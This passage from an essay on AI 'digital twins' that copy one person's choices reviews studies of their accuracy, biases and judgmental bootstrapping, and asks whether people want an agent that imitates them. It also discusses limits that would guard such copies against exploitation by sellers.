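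Copies also make a person's weaknesses easier to find. Tversky's students needed five weekly sessions to answer all his questions about gambles. Software could answer them in minutes, and a choice-by-choice copy would keep no record of earlier questions. A hotel could test 50 versions of its booking page on a copy of Ruth and use whichever sold the most breakfasts. Testing them on Ruth herself would take months, and she would probably switch hotels.

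Some of Ruth's protection comes from circumstances that her record may not capture. She sleeps on large decisions, mentions odd offers to friends and hangs up on salespeople. A good whole-conduct copy would include these habits where the record shows them. But if a broker's software contacts the copy directly, the offer may be unlike any Ruth has received. The copy then has to predict whether she would treat it as a sales call or as a message from someone she was already dealing with.

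Designers could prevent many of these losses with simple limits. The copy could have a monthly budget for fees, or a rule against paying to return to a flat it had given up. Cubitt and Sugden's result suggests that blocking money pumps doesn't require making all of Ruth's preferences consistent. The second limit would occasionally work against her, for example if the rent on A fell after she left, so the copy should be able to ask her for an exception.

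Such limits are sensible, but they may conflict with the proposed definition. If Ruth would have accepted another swap but the rule makes her AI refuse it, their policies differ, so by that definition the AI has become less aligned with her. The conflict disappears only if she would have set the same limit for herself. Anyone who adds the limit without knowing whether she would set it accepts that an AI can serve her better by departing from her policy.

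Framing is harder to guard against than cycles, because a single well-worded offer can do the harm, and a limit on repeated trades would not prevent that. The AI could reword each important offer and check whether its prediction of Ruth's answer changes. If it does, a good assistant would show her both versions and ask for her answer.

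## How well machines copy one person, and whether people want a copy

A copy can repeat Ruth's mistakes only if it has learned which mistakes she makes. Behavioural cloning would train a model on her record, but few people have a long enough record. Most researchers who want to copy individuals instead give a general-purpose language model a person's answers to earlier questions and tell it to answer new ones as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

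### How often people agree with themselves

Researchers compare a twin's accuracy with the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Suppose a twin correctly predicts 70 per cent of Ruth's answers. If she would give the same answers every time, the twin is missing a lot about her, but if she would repeat only 75 per cent of them a fortnight later, many of its misses may come from variation in her answers that nobody could predict.

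In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues compared how well a language model reproduced people's survey answers with how well people reproduced their own. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the model then used each transcript to answer a long social survey in that person's place. The model matched about 69 per cent of people's answers, while the people themselves matched about 81 per cent when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.85.

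In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for the same purpose, with 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions. Researchers build a twin from most of a person's answers and test it on 88 questions from 17 tasks, including framing and the Allais problem (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*). Participants repeated tasks in a final round and gave the same answer roughly 80 per cent of the time. Toubia and colleagues' twins predicted about 72 per cent of the answers correctly.

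Self-agreement isn't a hard upper limit on a copy's accuracy, since a smoothed copy can exceed it. The measure also counts every change of answer as noise. If Ruth sees both descriptions of her treatment and settles on one answer, her self-agreement falls, although a whole-conduct copy ought to change its answer too.

Dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's self-agreement can also make the twin look better than it is. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an AI agent with no information about a person still predicted 65 per cent of that person's choices, compared with 74 per cent for an agent given 13 of the person's earlier choices. Suppose these people would repeat 80 per cent of their own choices. The agent without personal information would then score 0.81, and the other 0.93. A more revealing measure is how much of the gap between 65 and 80 per cent the personal information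 closed, which is 9 points out of 15.

### Matching the group and missing the person

When 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 80 per cent of the time, but its answers don't distinguish Ruth from anyone else. Researchers can detect this by correlating people's answers with their twins' answers, one question at a time. The correlation is near 1 if the people who gave higher answers reliably have twins that did too, and near 0 if the twins' answers don't indicate who answered higher.

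Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran this check on Twin-2K-500 with six language models. Average accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, but most of the correlations were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce. The twins did much better when Zhang and Ma compared answers within one person, checking whether a twin gave high answers to the same questions as its original. That test is much easier, because a twin of almost anybody would correctly predict that Ruth prefers a holiday to a dental appointment.

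The twins also lacked many ordinary human biases. Zhang and Ma compared them with the human participants in 16 experiments, and the models reproduced between five and 11 of the results. None of the DeepSeek models showed the framing effect. One question tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses about the number of African countries, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 90 per cent of the time. In another, around 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing. With five of the models, fewer than 10 per cent of twins refused.

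A leaflet might not lead a twin like this to cancel Ruth's treatment. But the twin would probably give the same textbook answer for anyone, so this wouldn't show that it had found the choice she would make on reflection. It also tends to predict answers too close to the middle, overestimating low answers and underestimating high ones.

The twins also don't keep up well with changing circumstances, which a copy of a person's whole conduct should do. Using a second dataset, from the Covid-19 pandemic, Zhang and Ma tested whether telling the twins the date and what was happening at the time helped. With one DeepSeek model, accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 77.0 per cent whatever they added.

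Conversation also gives a model evidence about a person. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,100 people chat with a bot about everyday subjects, such as music, before making a decision. The decisions tested for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the existing arrangement. For example, when dividing a road-safety budget, 51 per cent of people chose a 60–40 split if it was the existing one, but only 14 per cent chose it if the existing split was 50–50.

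Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each person's chat and basic details, such as age and country, and asked them to predict the decision. The best result, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was a precision of 0.685, or roughly two in three predictions correct. The score fell only slightly when they replaced everything the person had said with random text, so the model was mostly predicting what people in general would do. But the experiment doesn't show that a model would ignore more useful evidence, because someone's opinion of 1990s music is little help in predicting how they would divide a budget.

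A larger study, Pilli and Nallur's *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), combines those 1,100 people with 548 others who faced framing problems. GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged from 48 to 76 per cent, depending on the problem, where tossing a coin would give 50. The study also compares the size of each bias in people and in the model. The measure, called Cohen's *h*, is 0 if the wording or the status quo makes no difference, and 3.14 if it determines every choice. These are the results after a short, easy chat:

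| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, told only that it is a participant | GPT-4.1, told to be highly biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of the disease problem | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Distance to a restaurant, in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Travel choice, with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Road-safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Choice between two college jobs | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

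GPT-4.1 showed the same biases as people but exaggerated all of them. Telling it to be biased increased the exaggeration in the restaurant and budget problems and reduced it in the other three. Pilli and Nallur also report that this instruction produced a strong bias in an investment problem where people had none. That comparison is doubtful, because by their own counts 74 per cent of people chose the moderate-risk company when it was the status quo and 22 per cent chose it when it wasn't.

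Part of the exaggeration may arise because Pilli and Nallur set the models to always give their most likely answer. Suppose a model assigns one of two options a 55 per cent chance under one wording and 45 per cent under another. The change in wording would shift 10 per cent of the model's answers if it sampled them, but all of them if it always gave the most likely one.

Better use of personal information has brought modest gains. Ye and colleagues turned participants' survey answers into profiles with sections on their background, decision-making and values. In a test with 100 participants and two small models, the profiles improved accuracy by just over one percentage point. Adding the decision-making section, which described the person's likely biases, brought no significant overall gain. The instructions for writing that section already classify framing, sunk-cost and Allais effects as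 not reliably predictable from a person's other answers.

*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 500 people's film ratings and found that a statistical correction helped more than giving the model extra ratings from each person. Each person's simulated twin had seen that person's ratings of other films, and the twins' ratings had an average correlation of 0.349 with the real ones. This rose to 0.406 when the model also saw how the person had rated the rest of the test films. For the correction, Fan and colleagues used the twins' answers to estimate how ratings of one film relate to ratings of the others, then applied that relationship to each person's real ratings. The correlation rose to 0.516. Squaring the correlations suggests that the original twins captured roughly 12 per cent of the difference between people, and the corrected predictions roughly 27 per cent.

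Current twins are therefore closest to a smoothed copy of a typical person, adjusted slightly towards Ruth. Stronger models now exist, but they may not be better copies. GPT-5 predicted individuals less accurately than GPT-4.1 in Pilli and Nallur's first study, while the newest DeepSeek model that Zhang and Ma tested reproduced more human biases than its predecessors. Training a model on one person's long record, as chess researchers have done with champions, might produce a much better copy.

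The safety argument for copying offers little support for using these twins now. They get more than a quarter of people's answers wrong, and people's own inconsistency accounts for only part of that. Ruth's twin might ignore a seller's wording that would influence her, or respond to one far more strongly than she would.

### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

An inaccurate copy of a person can make better decisions than the person does. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that added up the test scores, weighted to best predict the clinician's judgements rather than the patients' true diagnoses. Yet the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians. On average, the clinicians' judgements had a correlation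 of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' had 0.31.

Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. It works because a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same scores, while a clinician may be tired or distracted. Suppose a clinician's judgement *J* is the sum of a consistent part *M*, which the formula captures, and a random part *e* that has nothing to do with *M* or the true diagnosis *T*. Then

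r(*J*, *T*) = r(*M*, *T*) × SD(*M*) / SD(*J*)

where r is a correlation and SD is a standard deviation, which measures how much something varies. Because *J* contains extra variation, SD(*M*) is smaller than SD(*J*), so the clinician's correlation with the truth is weaker than the formula's. If the ratio is 0.8 and the formula has a correlation of 0.50, the clinician has one of 0.40.

Systematic errors are part of *M*, so the formula keeps them. Suppose Ruth's estimates for a 40-minute commute average 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 8. Her average squared error is 10² + 8², or 164. A model that always gives her average estimate has a squared error of 10², or 100. More data would measure her average more precisely, but wouldn't move the model's answer closer to 40.

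The formula can also leave out useful observations. If a clinician notices that a patient is confused about the date, and the test scores don't reflect it, the formula omits the resulting change of judgement along with the clinician's slips. Bootstrapping helps when the slips it removes do more harm than the loss of such observations.

Later work by the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan suggests that imitation contributed little to the formulas' success. They chose weights at random, except that each test score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients, these random formulas had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses, almost as high as that of the formulas that copied clinicians. Most of the benefit seems to come from applying any sensible rule consistently. A formula fitted to the true diagnoses did much better, at 0.46, but no one has a list of correct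 answers about which flat Ruth should prefer.

Ellis and Huang provide the closest equivalent for personal choices. Besides testing AI agents, they fitted a standard economic model to each person's 13 choices between lotteries. The model has one number for how cautious the person is and another for how erratically they choose. It predicted 75 per cent of later choices and the agent predicted 74 per cent, a difference that is not statistically significant.

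This economic model can't represent the kind of systematic inconsistency Allais described. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. Many people now switch to the $40. In the model, dividing both chances by four also divides the value of both options by four, so the $30 option must remain the better one. The model can treat the switch only as a slip. It still predicted as well as the AI agent, and a more flexible model that allows for the switch gave similar results.

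A designer who judges copies by overall accuracy could therefore unknowingly end up with one that leaves out some of a person's inconsistencies. Whether that helps the person depends on whether they would see those inconsistencies as mistakes.

### Showing an AI what to do, or telling it

After participants had made their first 13 choices and written their instructions, Ellis and Huang had them decide which of the two an AI agent acting for them should see. Participants then made 13 new choices themselves, which served as the test. An agent's choice could determine a participant's bonus, so everyone had a reason to write clearly and choose carefully. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

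The agent that saw past choices did slightly better on average. Just two choices worked as well as the written instructions, as long as they came from the harder problems or from those designed to reveal Allais's pattern.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote them instead, based on a person's 13 choices, an agent following them predicted 73 per cent of later choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' own and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. People who showed Allais-type inconsistencies were harder to predict by either method. Each additional inconsistency, up to four, reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with past choices.

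Results varied widely between people. The agent given their past choices predicted better for 46 per cent of participants, the agent given their instructions did so for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56 per cent of participants picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from guessing. Most were trying to choose well, since 82 per cent picked an agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other. Those who picked the agent given their instructions believed it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

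The less accurate agent can still be the right choice. Suppose Ruth knows that large prizes tempt her too easily, and she tells her agent to ignore them. If she later gives in, the agent will have predicted her choice wrongly but done what she asked. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they choose.

An agent that has both a person's instructions and a record of their past choices must decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude's predictions from the instructions and from the past choices were different lotteries in 25 per cent of cases. In those cases, a Claude agent given both followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent of the time when its own two predictions conflicted. So whether an assistant does what Ruth says or what she usually does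 may depend on which company's model she uses.

### Delegating to a copy or to a calculator

Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, working with another colleague, tested more directly whether people want a copy. Participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected value, or average winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they would, based on their past choices. The researchers' summary gives no figures for these results.

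People mostly kept to their initial decision about delegating. Only those using the algorithm based on their past choices changed their minds more often after a lottery had paid them nothing. The researchers rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main reason for the difference between the two groups.

This may be because people want an algorithm to be better than they are at something. Computers are obviously good at calculating averages, while a copy offers only what people already have. But the descriptions may also have mattered. Participants heard that the second algorithm relied on "modern decision science", which is vaguer than maximising an average, and some may have preferred a method they understood. The second algorithm also avoided clearly inferior choices, so even this experiment didn't offer anyone a copy that kept all their mistakes, and it can't show how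 many people would want one.

People who delegate a decision don't always expect a better one. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) let about 800 people delegate a choice between real-money lotteries to someone who had invested before them. A surprisingly large share did so even when the choice was trivial. Freer and colleagues suggest many wanted someone else to blame. If so, people would find a copy of themselves an unattractive delegate, because they would recognise its bad choices as their own. That might help explain why people abandoned the copying algorithm after winning nothing, but neither experiment tested this.

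### Advice, drafts and actions

What people want from an AI also depends on what it will do for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisers would say:

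- go to the party, because being there shows that you care;
- go to the party, because turning up strengthens your reputation;
- stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40 per cent of the time. They picked the adviser that agreed with them on both 31 per cent of the time, and the one that agreed only on the decision 29 per cent of the time. The preference is modest, since picking at random would give each adviser a third, but it suggests that many people don't want advice from something that agrees with them completely. They may prefer to hear the case for the other side based on values they share.

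Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from their values, without asking what they would do, so the adviser that agreed on both points was not quite a copy. Someone who values friendship may still stay at home and work, and a faithful copy would do the same.

Participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants, and could refuse all three advisers. They no longer preferred the dissenting adviser, but they didn't clearly prefer another one either. Refusals rose with how much control the AI would have. People turned down every adviser in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult it, 27 per cent when it would draft messages, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The consulting and acting figures come from the same six tasks, so the AI's role probably explains the difference between them, but drafting involved different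 situations. People who held one of the competing values much more strongly than the other were more likely to refuse advice and drafts, although in principle an AI that shared their values should have suited them best.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might take on. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than health or professional ones. They wanted less automation where they feared it would make their lives less fulfilling, an effect that even a perfect copy would have.

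Everyone who wanted some automation also described how the AI should do the task. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 66.2 per cent included a request for help or collaboration and 48.0 per cent included a request for the AI to do the work itself, with many including both. Only 16.4 per cent included a request for the AI to adapt to the person's preferences, history or circumstances, about the same as the 17.2 per cent that emphasised accuracy or safety. Just 8.8 per cent explicitly mentioned keeping the right to review or approve the result, although other people may have taken that right for granted.

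These answers describe hypothetical agents, and people may behave differently once an agent is saving them an hour a day. People sometimes accept help that departs from their habits, as most workers did in Save More Tomorrow. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents could ask for an AI that adapted to their history, but that can mean working around their bad habits as well as repeating them. If Ruth asked an assistant to learn from her past purchases, she might want it to buy her usual coffee and talk her out of buying another rowing machine.
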